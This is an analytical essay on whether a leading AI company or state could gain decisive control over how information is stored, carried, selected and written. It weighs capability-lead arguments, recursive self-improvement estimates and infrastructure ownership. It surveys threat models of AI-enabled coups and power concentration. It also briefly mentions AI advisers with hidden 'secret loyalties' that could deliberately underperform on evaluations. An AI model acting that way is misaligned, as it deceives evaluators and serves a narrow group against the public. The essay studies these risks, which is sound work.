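# Could an AI Leader Gain Decisive Control over How Information Is Stored and Spread?

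## What is the claim, and what would count as decisive control?

An AI leader is whoever has the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time, whether a company, a state, or a small group inside either. Some writers on the risks of AI argue that such a leader could dominate the world's information: the records people hold, the channels that carry them, and the answers people get to their questions. In the strongest version of the claim, the leader could determine what most people know and believe, and its opponents could do nothing about it for years. In weaker versions, the leader would heavily influence opinion, but opponents could still respond.

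*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives an early version of the claim, with two routes to such control. If only a few organisations can build advanced systems, they can use them to spread the accounts they favour. If everybody can build them, large amounts of AI-generated falsehood may lead people to rely on the few sources they still trust. Either way, the number of trusted sources shrinks and a small part of society controls the popular account of events. The second route doesn't require an AI leader, and the owner of a trusted newspaper could benefit from it as easily as the owner of an AI.

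By January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, was making a similar point about his own industry. He called AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that they have large data centres and the best models, and that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could "brainwash" through their products. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* also lists four tools he thought autocracies could use against their citizens, including personalised propaganda kept up over years.

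*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, goes further and says the concentration already exists. According to the survey, five companies control the foundation models (the large general-purpose systems on which other firms build products), and this will be nearly impossible to reverse. But five competing companies are not a single leader, and that difference matters a great deal to the argument.

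### Four things a leader might control

"Control of information" covers several powers that different people hold today. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory has poisoned a river. Storage is keeping the report, whether on the paper's servers, in a web archive, on a reader's laptop or in a bound volume in a library. Transmission is carrying it through cables, satellites, networks and hosting services. Selection is the choice of what a given reader sees, made by a search engine, a social media feed, an editor or an AI assistant. Writing is producing the content, which includes both the original report and the shorter account that most people encounter.

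Someone who controls every place the report is stored can destroy it, or alter it without later readers being able to tell. Someone who controls transmission can delay it, but the copies survive and will spread again when the blockage ends. Someone who controls selection leaves the report intact and available to anyone who knows to look for it, but ensures that few people look.

An AI assistant, meaning a conversational product such as ChatGPT or Gemini, both selects information and writes the text that presents it. A search engine that buries the river story still shows its users pages that other people wrote. An assistant can write a fluent history of the factory that omits the poisoning, and the user has no list of results that might reveal the omission. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) separates the two powers for a related reason, listing "epistemic"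 and "narrative" power alongside economic, authoritative and physical power. It also points out that an AI system's output need not be true to have this effect, because people often treat incomplete or invented answers as reliable, and their reliance gives the system power over what passes for knowledge. The paper describes AI systems themselves as the centres of power, whereas the claim about an AI leader places the power with the people who own and train the systems.

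### Four tests

Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs define the wider danger in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They start from the sociologist Max Weber and take power to mean an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". In their account, power concentration becomes extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment could come about because loyal AI systems replace the generals and officials whose cooperation rulers used to need, because people's labour no longer gives them bargaining power, or because a society comes to rely on AI systems and has no alternative left.

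They allow for an epistemic form of this, in which an actor uses its control over AI-mediated information to shape what populations know and believe. The means they list include censorship, disinformation, persuasion and using algorithms to choose what people see. They also list unequal access to AI-powered analysis, which could let a leader understand events far better than anyone else without hiding anything or lying.

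Decisive control over information is a narrower idea than theirs, and it doesn't have to last as long. It is the power to determine what most people can find and keep, for years and despite resistance, with no workable way around it. This definition sets four tests.

Reach is the share of a population that the power covers, and any claim about it has to name the population, since control of one country is different from control of the world. Resistance concerns whether control holds when courts, rivals, journalists or hackers work against the controller. Duration means years, long enough to outlast an election, a lawsuit or a competitor's next product. Substitutes are other ways to find or keep the information that ordinary people are able and willing to use. A method that takes technical skill and risks a prison sentence is of little use to most of them.

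The reach test may be too strict for some purposes. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that narrower groups probably check concentrated power better than the general public. She asked how journalists will get information in ten or twenty years, and how the Supreme Court will analyse it. A leader that shaped what a few thousand judges, reporters and legislators could find would fail the reach test but might still get its way politically.

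Influence is weaker than decisive control. An advertiser, a newspaper or a popular assistant has influence when it shifts what some people believe, and that influence can be large even while opponents continue to respond. Market dominance is different from both, because it describes a share of use or revenue. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns of a few AI operators holding a disproportionate share of the economic value of all information. That would be serious for authors and publishers, but readers could still find what those authors wrote.

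Two familiar cases show how the tests work: an imagined search engine that handles nine in ten of a country's queries, and a totalitarian censor with a police force.

| Test | Dominant search engine | Totalitarian censor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Most people, for selection only | Most people inside the border, for storage, transmission, selection and writing |
| Resistance | Weak against courts, regulators and publishers | Strong, because the censor can jail opponents |
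| Duration | Years, for as long as users stay | Years to decades |
| Substitutes | Many, and easy to use | Few, and risky to use |
| Result | Market dominance and strong influence | Decisive control within one territory |

The search engine scores well on reach and can do so for a long time, but it fails the other two tests. If it drops the river story, the newspaper can send the link to its subscribers, a rival engine can list the page, and a court can order the company to restore it. The censor relies on force, which blocks most of those responses at once, but its score for substitutes is still not perfect. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* discusses China's Great Firewall, a set of technical measures that limits citizens' access to foreign sources, alongside the Tor Project, whose software aims to keep users anonymous and thwart government intrusion. The Nazi state lasted twelve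 years and the Soviet Union about seventy, so both pass a duration test set in years but fail one set in centuries.

A company that leads in AI starts out like a search engine, with great reach but little protection against a court order. To gain decisive control, it would need something like a censor's power to defeat opposition, through either technical means or an alliance with a government. A state that leads in AI already has that power at home but would need to extend its reach abroad.

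### The argument, premise by premise

Writers on the subject seldom lay out the whole chain, but it comes to this:

1. The lead. One AI leader gets well ahead of every rival and stays ahead long enough to use the advantage.
2. The route. Its lead gives it at least one of the following: ownership of the machines and networks that hold and carry information; the ability to break into systems that other people own; or ownership of the assistants through which most people learn things.
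3. The effect. By that route the leader can determine what most people find and keep, and so shape what they believe.
4. No timely resistance. Governments, rivals and users fail to stop it before its position is secure.

If all four hold, the leader has decisive control. The capability lead in the first premise is the gap between the leader's best AI and its nearest rival's, measured in time or performance. This lead can be smaller than what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow world domination.

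The routes are alternatives, and the leader needs only one of them. The other premises apply to nearly every version of the argument. A cloud company could own much of the world's storage without having the best model, so owning infrastructure can give a company some control without a capability lead. Erasing a record works without persuading anybody, because readers cannot find what no longer exists. *Extreme power concentration*, a map of the field on the forum LessWrong, treats a decisive lead as amplifying the concentration of power, and argues that automation shifts power from workers to the owners of capital even where several rivals have comparable AI. Only the premise about resistance has no exceptions, because a leader that somebody stops in time does not have decisive control by any route.

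As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose each of the three routes has an independent one-in-three chance of opening. The chance that at least one opens is then 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70. If the shared premises (the lead, the effect and the failure of resistance) have a chance of one half each, the probability for the full argument is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.70, or about 9 per cent. Proving that one route is closed for good would lower this to about 7 per cent, while only halving the chance of a lead would lower it to about 4 per cent. The shared premises therefore deserve more scrutiny than any single route.

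The weakest assumption in that calculation is that the premises are independent. A leader far enough ahead to break into other people's systems would probably also be better at outmanoeuvring regulators, in which case multiplying the probabilities understates the danger. But a conspicuous lead might also frighten rivals and governments into acting early, and then the product would overstate it. Nobody has good estimates for any of these quantities.

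The opposite mistake is to treat evidence for one premise as evidence for the rest. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that every step in a pathway to catastrophe requires its own argument, and that support for one step does not automatically support the whole. For example, they argue that growing dependence on AI to make decisions does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Similarly, a company's hundred million users are evidence of its reach, but not evidence that it meets the other three tests.

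### Where information fits in a wider bid for power

Most of these writers think a leader who won control of information would gain other kinds of power too. The fullest account of how these kinds of power combine is *Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. She describes three dynamics that could leave a few people making all important decisions. The first is a power grab, in which people use AI to seize control of existing institutions, for instance through an automated military coup. The second is economic forces, which could make some actors so rich that they can ignore those institutions. The third is epistemic interference, which erodes people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest, whether or not anyone intends it.

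Hadshar suggests four sources of epistemic interference. Companies and governments may hide what their AI can do and how they are using it. Progress may be so fast that only people with the best AI and the most computing power can follow it. AI advisers may favour the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to (called a secret loyalty when it is hidden) or because nobody checked what their training would teach them. Finally, those with superior AI may run persuasion campaigns more intense than any so far, such as a separate effort for each member of Congress that includes money and AI help for their re-election campaign. She is unsure how well such campaigns would work, and thinks people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good.

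Secrecy and speed do not fit the idea of a leader controlling what people can find. Speed could leave most people confused even if every document were public. Epistemic interference is therefore broader than control of information, and evidence that people are confused about AI does little to show that anyone decides what they may read.

Hadshar writes in the 80,000 Hours article that epistemic interference "in isolation probably won't lead to extreme AI-enabled power concentration". She sounds more alarmed in *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the article, where she writes that the dynamic might be extremely important and might have an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too. She also found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen in practice. The two judgements are compatible, because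 confusion can keep people from noticing that somebody is amassing an army or a fortune, even though it doesn't provide either. In the numbered argument, epistemic interference bears on the premise about resistance.

In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026), Hadshar cites historical evidence that freedom of expression and civil society freedoms are usually the first to go when a democracy decays, and research that treats coups as coordination games in which control of the information environment is key. She presents the post as a half-hour sketch of the favourable case only, and notes that other scholars find that the capture of courts and law enforcement comes first. If would-be autocrats take the courts before the press, then their control of information results partly from power they already have, and an AI leader that began with information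 alone would be attempting something with less precedent.

The invented scenario in the 80,000 Hours article supports this, perhaps unintentionally. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government then consolidates all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council. Apex uses its early lead to win three of the nine seats and to supply the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, which would give the combined firm 60 per cent of the computing power behind US AI systems. Economic models produced for the council predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he does. Citizens who ask their AI advisers, mostly weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models,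 hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the nation, and the attempt to block it fails. By 2035 news analysis, government briefings and personal advice all pass through systems that the executives control, and hardly anyone can get an unbiased picture of what has happened.

Apex ends up with something close to decisive control over selection and writing within the United States, without anyone erasing an archive or cutting a cable. Its technical lead over its rivals is a matter of months, and it gains control of information after winning a place inside the state. The story is fiction, as Hadshar says. It illustrates how a modest lead, quickly turned into political position, could later make control of information possible, which is a narrower claim than the one about a runaway leader.

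Social theory also offers a reason to doubt that information alone would be enough. The LessWrong map uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. Holders of one kind can convert it into another, as when a businessman funds a politician, but the kinds are usually quite independent, and a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. A leader that shaped what people believe would have ideological power, but would still have to convert it into the other kinds before its opponents used theirs.

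### The sceptics' reply

One reason to doubt the claim is that information is easy to copy. To suppress a document, a censor has to find every copy, because a reader needs only one. The river story may be on servers in a dozen countries, on thousands of phones and in libraries on paper, which an AI can't edit. AI models are also easy to copy. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can run it and ask the question that the leader's assistant evades. The LessWrong map acknowledges that open weights spread the models around, but argues that running AI at scale still depends on a few chip makers and cloud companies. That dependence matters for a service with a hundred million users, but very little for a newspaper that wants to check one fact.

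Another reply is that the leading developer has close rivals. Hadshar raises this objection to her own argument in the 80,000 Hours article. The feedback from AI that improves AI may be weak, in which case no developer could gain and hold a large lead. When several assistants of similar quality are on sale, competitors have a commercial reason to expose slanted answers, and suspicious users can ask another assistant the same question. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI advice became bad enough, people might stop using it altogether. But she fears a bias too mild to drive people away, at a time when events move too fast for anyone to follow without AI.

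States also hold force. A government can arrest executives, seize a data centre or break up a company, and no lead in AI research changes that until machines can fight. The 80,000 Hours article accepts that voters, civil society and the media will try very hard to keep their power, "if they are able to tell what's going on". That condition is fair, and epistemic interference would make it harder to meet. A more serious weakness is that state force is a check only on a company. If the AI leader is a state, or a company that has made itself part of one, as Apex does, the police are on the leader's side and the strongest remaining check is other states. A single world power would have no rivals like those that, as Hadshar observed in the interview, conquered Nazi Germany and eventually outcompeted the Soviet Union.

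## Could one AI developer get far enough ahead, and stay there?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom framed the question behind the argument's first premise, that one AI developer could gain a lasting lead. In his account, the answer depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, a project with a few months' head start would finish before its nearest rival had begun. If the change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and keep one another in check.

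Many people who expected gradual progress concluded that no single project could win, because they thought it would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

### Why a short lead might be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued against this reasoning in 2019. He assumed the gradual picture favoured by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but ten to a hundred times faster. On several occasions in the past 300 years, he claimed, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would probably have beaten everyone. No state got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries. But if change comes ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent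 lead is between about four months and three years, and technology companies get that far ahead of competitors fairly often.

The leader also has to keep its lead, which Kokotajlo explored with a toy model. In the model, each project either publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, and it can use its own secrets plus everything public. The project with the most secrets has the most to work with, so it discovers things a little faster than the project in second place. The gap between them widens, even though the rest of the world combined discovers far more than the leader.

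Spies and leaks could erode a developer's lead, just as they undermined England's attempt to keep its early industrial machinery at home. Kokotajlo replied that a company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can, and that faster research won't make people leak ten times as much. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union made its first bomb four years after the United States. He estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to take over if progress were gradual.

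Christiano objected that a project which keeps its inventions to itself has little to sell, so it cannot pay for the chips, energy and other people's inventions it needs. Projects that trade would overtake it. This is a good objection to total secrecy, but a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies do the same when they charge for a model's answers and keep its parameters on their own servers.

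### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Within months Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument, and he later recommended against including the post in a review of the year's best work. He had confused two measures of a lead. One is the number of discoveries that the leader has and its rival lacks. The other is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's current position. When everyone speeds up, the rival makes the same number of discoveries in less time.

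He explained it with two identical cars accelerating on the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research helps every project, the distance still grows slightly. But the gap in seconds becomes much smaller, because both cars are moving so fast.

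Suppose a rival is three months behind, and progress then becomes ten times faster for everyone.

| | Rival's lag on the calendar | What the lag is worth in progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 3 months | 3 months |
| After it, if the lag stays fixed in time | 3 months | 30 months |
| After it, if the lag stays fixed in ideas | about 9 days | 3 months |

Thirty months is roughly the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). If the closest rival's lag stays fixed in time, the leader would have the equivalent of GPT-5 while the rival still had GPT-4. If the lag stays fixed in ideas, the leader is never further ahead than it was before the speed-up, and it has nine days to use its lead before the rival reaches the same point.

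Whether the leader can stay ahead depends on how much of the progress it produces itself. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader contributes only a small part and takes the rest from public research, holding a three-year lead through the whole transition is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that a lead of between four months and three years would be enough if a project could hold it, and he guessed that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the outset could probably do so.

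One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, which would make a shorter lead in time matter less. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". For control of information, both leads matter. A lead in ideas lets the leader do things others can't, such as breaking into a system they can't yet defend. But the leader also needs enough time to finish taking control, because lawsuits, elections and data centre construction won't run ten times faster.

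### Whether automated research would favour the leader

If AI systems do the research inside the company that owns them, a smaller share of progress comes from papers and conferences that everyone can follow. Automated research therefore makes it more likely that the lag, measured in time, stays constant.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people could gain "exclusive access" to the most powerful AI. They expect fewer projects at the frontier, because training costs are rising steeply and governments may merge the projects that remain. They also expect the first project that automates AI research to pull ahead quickly. Companies already use new models internally for months before selling them, and once progress accelerates, the same delay would create a much larger hidden gap between internal and public models. Access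 could also narrow within each company, they argue, because many employees now need the best models to do their jobs, but if AI replaces them, a handful of executives may be the only people left with access.

None of this lengthens the leader's head start in calendar time. A rival that automates its research three months after the leader will follow the same curve three months late. To extend its head start, the leader would have to take other steps, and Forethought suggests it could buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors, or sabotage them. All three depend on money or political influence as well as on better AI, and the first two are hard to hide.

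A government could extend a lead much more simply, by merging its country's leading laboratories. Since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every model at the frontier of capability, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. If the US government merged the leading American laboratories, the new project's nearest rival would be Chinese, and its lead would grow to about seven months without any new discovery. If AI progress then became ten times faster and the lag stayed at seven months, the lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. The United States also had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, compared with China's 15 per cent, Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations.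 He warns that if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs huge amounts of computing power, energy and capital, countries outside the top two may never catch up.

This kind of lead also lasts only as long as progress keeps accelerating. If the leader's progress hits a ceiling, the rival reaches it three months later and the gap closes. So whether a leader can stay ahead depends a good deal on how much AI speeds up AI research, and for how long.

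### How strong the feedback is so far

The most careful attempt to measure it is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by nine economists and AI researchers. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without further growth in human staff or computing power. They conclude that the product of three quantities must exceed 1.

AI progress would set off a self-sustaining acceleration in research if the product of three quantities exceeded 1. The first is the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. The paper sets it at 1, because it estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is the gain in capability from better algorithms. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score,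 and the score rises by an estimated 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The second quantity, how much one extra point of capability adds to research effort, is the hardest to measure, so the paper calculates how large it must be for the product to exceed 1. The answer is about 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5). The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents, which write and edit software on their own, is 9 per cent and rising. The product is therefore about 0.6, which means that AI is speeding up research but not yet setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

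This result is fragile because it depends on uncertain estimates of growth. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year if one counts every stage of training. Using that figure in their formula and changing nothing else roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the current 9 per cent would already exceed. An error in the other direction is just as possible. They note that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than they assume, each unit of it is achieving less, and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They add that the evidence for bottlenecks isn't overwhelming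 and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Developers' own figures suggest that AI is speeding up their work, though it is hard to know what the figures measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them. Technical workers told METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a fourfold gain. The number of lines of code that each engineer merged per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but discoveries need not rise in proportion to merged code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change in working habits behind such numbers. Staff used chatbots for short snippets of code until 2025, then moved to agents that could write entire files.

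OpenAI's spending follows a similar pattern. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. The chart does not show how much research the money bought.

Where researchers have measured the output directly, the results are more modest. METR gave six AI models a task from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further one per cent took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. The models started from a highly optimised version, and each had a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, they made only small contributions. One explanation is that AI still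 picks the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and notes that several prominent researchers describe AI's work so far as picking low-hanging fruit.

If so, the likely result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half the computing power, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would slow again until something improved the other process. A spurt would favour the leader for a while, but its rivals could make the same easy gains a few months later.

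### How often the top position changes hands

Public rankings so far show no developer pulling far ahead of the others. GPT-4 led the capabilities index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports 17 leading models between then and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks in first place. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was in the lead when the count was announced in early July.

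The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", which overstates the turnover because the count is of models, and a company that replaces its own leading model keeps the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, for example, held first place consecutively for a combined 194 days. On the scores that Epoch AI published with its count, OpenAI also led from 11 December 2025 until at least June 2026, with a succession of models. Measured by company, recent leads have lasted half a year at a time.

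They were also very thin. The scores below come from the same data. The last column, calculated from them, gives the time between a leading model first reaching each score and the developer matching it.

| Developer | Best-scoring model, June 2026 | Score | Released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 23 April | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 9 June | 7 weeks |
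| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 19 February | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 8 April | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 19 May | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 16 June | 7 months |

In June, OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points, but the margin of error on each score is several points. Small revisions can change the order. In a slightly earlier edition of the scores, Google rather than OpenAI was ahead for two weeks in February and March. An organisation that needed the best available AI in June 2026 could have bought it from either OpenAI or Anthropic and noticed little difference.

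Z.ai's model is open-weight, so anyone with the hardware can run it beyond the company's reach. This makes open-weight models an important check on a leader that controls the popular assistants. Their lag behind the best closed models seems to be growing slightly, but it is still well under a year. Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure is based on a generous test, in which an open model has caught up once its score is no longer significantly worse than the closed model's. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly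 because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

### Models that the rankings leave out

Rankings can only include models that outsiders have tested. Epoch AI warns that the leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the gap between closed and open models may be wider than it looks. Its data lists an unreleased Google system for mathematical research without a score. Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public could use it.

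In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability usually exists for three to nine months before it is announced. He expects this delay to grow because executives would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and rivals racing harder, and because automated research would let them involve fewer people who might leak. The one recent case with approximate dates suggests a shorter delay. OpenAI's spending on coding agents jumped in late July 2026, and Willison guesses that staff got GPT-6 Astra then, before its release in September, though a small team presumably had it earlier.

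Rivals withhold models too, so a company's true lead is its public lead plus its own release delay minus its rival's. Suppose a company is two months ahead in the rankings. If it holds models back for nine months and its rival for three, it is really eight months ahead. If the delays are reversed, it is four months behind. The big closed laboratories all have similar reasons for delay, so their delays may largely cancel out. But the rankings understate the lag of open-weight developers that publish as soon as they can. If those developers don't delay at all and Kokotajlo's guess is right, open models really lag by seven to thirteen months.

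Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Forethought observed in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and that a model with a secret loyalty could deliberately underperform when evaluators tested it. Still, secrecy may work better against the public than against a determined competitor. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress, as *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* notes, but not from Soviet intelligence. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn of an American breakthrough whether or not Americans do. A secretive leader might therefore be less far ahead of its rivals than it hoped, but still know much more about its models than the courts, journalists and voters who might want to stop it.

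### Whether slow adoption would blunt a lead

Some researchers doubt that even a large lead in the laboratory would give a developer power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from their adoption. Adoption depends on how quickly people, companies and regulators change their habits, and it is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. If AI follows the same pattern, rivals will catch up with a developer that is three months ahead long before customers make much use of its advances.

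Some evidence supports the view that AI will be adopted slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average the executives expected a productivity gain of only 1.4 per cent over the next three. Several governments are also counting on slow adoption. Segal writes that countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

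The usual reply is that a leader doesn't need the whole economy to adopt its AI. Forethought argues that exclusive access to the best systems would be dangerous even if governments and armies had deployed very little AI, since the leader could itself use those systems for planning, persuasion or hacking. A model by Cunningham and colleagues gives this reply some theoretical support. In one version, AI gets rapidly better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, while the broad skills that raise economic output hardly change. AI progress could then be well into an acceleration inside a few companies while executives elsewhere truthfully reported no effect.

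But under the same model, the leader's gains would be limited. AI is most likely to improve fastest at skills where a computer can easily check the result, such as coding and much of mathematics. Running a political campaign or judging what will persuade a hostile public gives slower and less certain feedback. Rapid progress limited to easily checked skills would therefore help most with breaking into computer systems, and much less with changing minds. It would do little to speed up buying networks or building data centres.

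Control through AI assistants is a special case because the leader can rely on users it already has. A hospital may take years to approve a new diagnostic system, but a company with an established assistant can move its users to a new model overnight.

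## Who owns the machines and networks that hold and carry information?

An AI leader that owned the world's servers and cables could delete files, switch off connections or turn customers away without breaking into anything or persuading anyone. But this route to control works only if the company with the best AI also owns the infrastructure or can get it. The companies with the best models today rent most of their machines, while those that own the most machines grew large years before ChatGPT by selling books, software or advertising.

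### From the chip to the phone

Suppose a reader in Lisbon opens the American newspaper's report about the poisoned river on her phone. The newspaper keeps the file on a server in a data centre, probably one owned by a cloud company. The file crosses the Atlantic by cable, though a reader somewhere remote may receive it by satellite. Often a content-delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages in many cities so that they load faster, supplies the page from nearby. Her phone's operating system displays it in a browser or in an app from an app store. Each company along the way could interfere, though their powers to do so differ greatly.

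| Layer | Largest holders | What an owner could do | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia designs over 60% of AI computing capacity; Google owns about 25% (end of 2025) | Refuse or delay sales; switch off machines it owns | Chips from Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei; ordinary processors for storage |
| Data centres and cloud storage | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% of cloud spending (third quarter of 2026) | Refuse service, slow or delete; read whatever customers have not encrypted with their own keys | Other clouds, a customer's own servers, offline copies |
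| Undersea cables | Telecoms groups, Google and Meta, among about 600 systems in service or planned (2025) | Stop or slow traffic; copy it, mostly in encrypted form | Other cables on busy routes; almost none for some islands |
| Satellites | Starlink, with roughly two-thirds of all working satellites (2025) | Refuse service to an area or a single terminal; slow it | Cables and mobile networks where they exist; smaller rivals |
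| Content-delivery networks | Cloudflare, used by about 20% of websites (2025) | Read, alter, slow or refuse to deliver pages | Akamai, Fastly, Amazon; delivery from the site's own server |
| Operating systems and app stores | Google's Android about 72%, Apple's iOS about 28% of phones (2025) | Remove apps, change the software, in principle read the screen | Websites; direct installation on Android; other devices |

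The figure for Nvidia's share of AI computing capacity comes from Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian article on Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia's position is even stronger in chips for running AI agents. The Russian site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that in mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell family supplied about 73 per cent of the capacity for running agents but only half of the world's peak computing power. Agents have to keep long documents in memory, which favours systems with plenty of memory and fast links between chips. Epoch AI calculated these capacities, and when it checked its method on one real model, a Blackwell system delivered about half the predicted output.

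This gives Nvidia power over AI developers, but very little over readers. It can refuse to sell chips, but it can't read what buyers store, and it said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. A newspaper can also keep its archive on ordinary disks and processors, without AI chips.

Cloud companies are much closer to the records. The shares in the table come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), which uses data from Synergy Research Group, a market analyst. The top three companies together took 61 per cent of spending. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the figure at 63 per cent a year earlier.

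Spending overstates how much of the world's information these companies hold. AI services now make up about a third of the cloud market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and a customer who pays to run a model may store very little. Many organisations also keep their own machines. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 36 per cent of all computing workloads ran in the cloud in 2025, and an equal share ran on customers' own premises. If the three companies' share of cloud workloads matched their share of cloud spending, they would run about 22 per cent of all workloads. This figure is rough because spending is not a direct measure of workloads.

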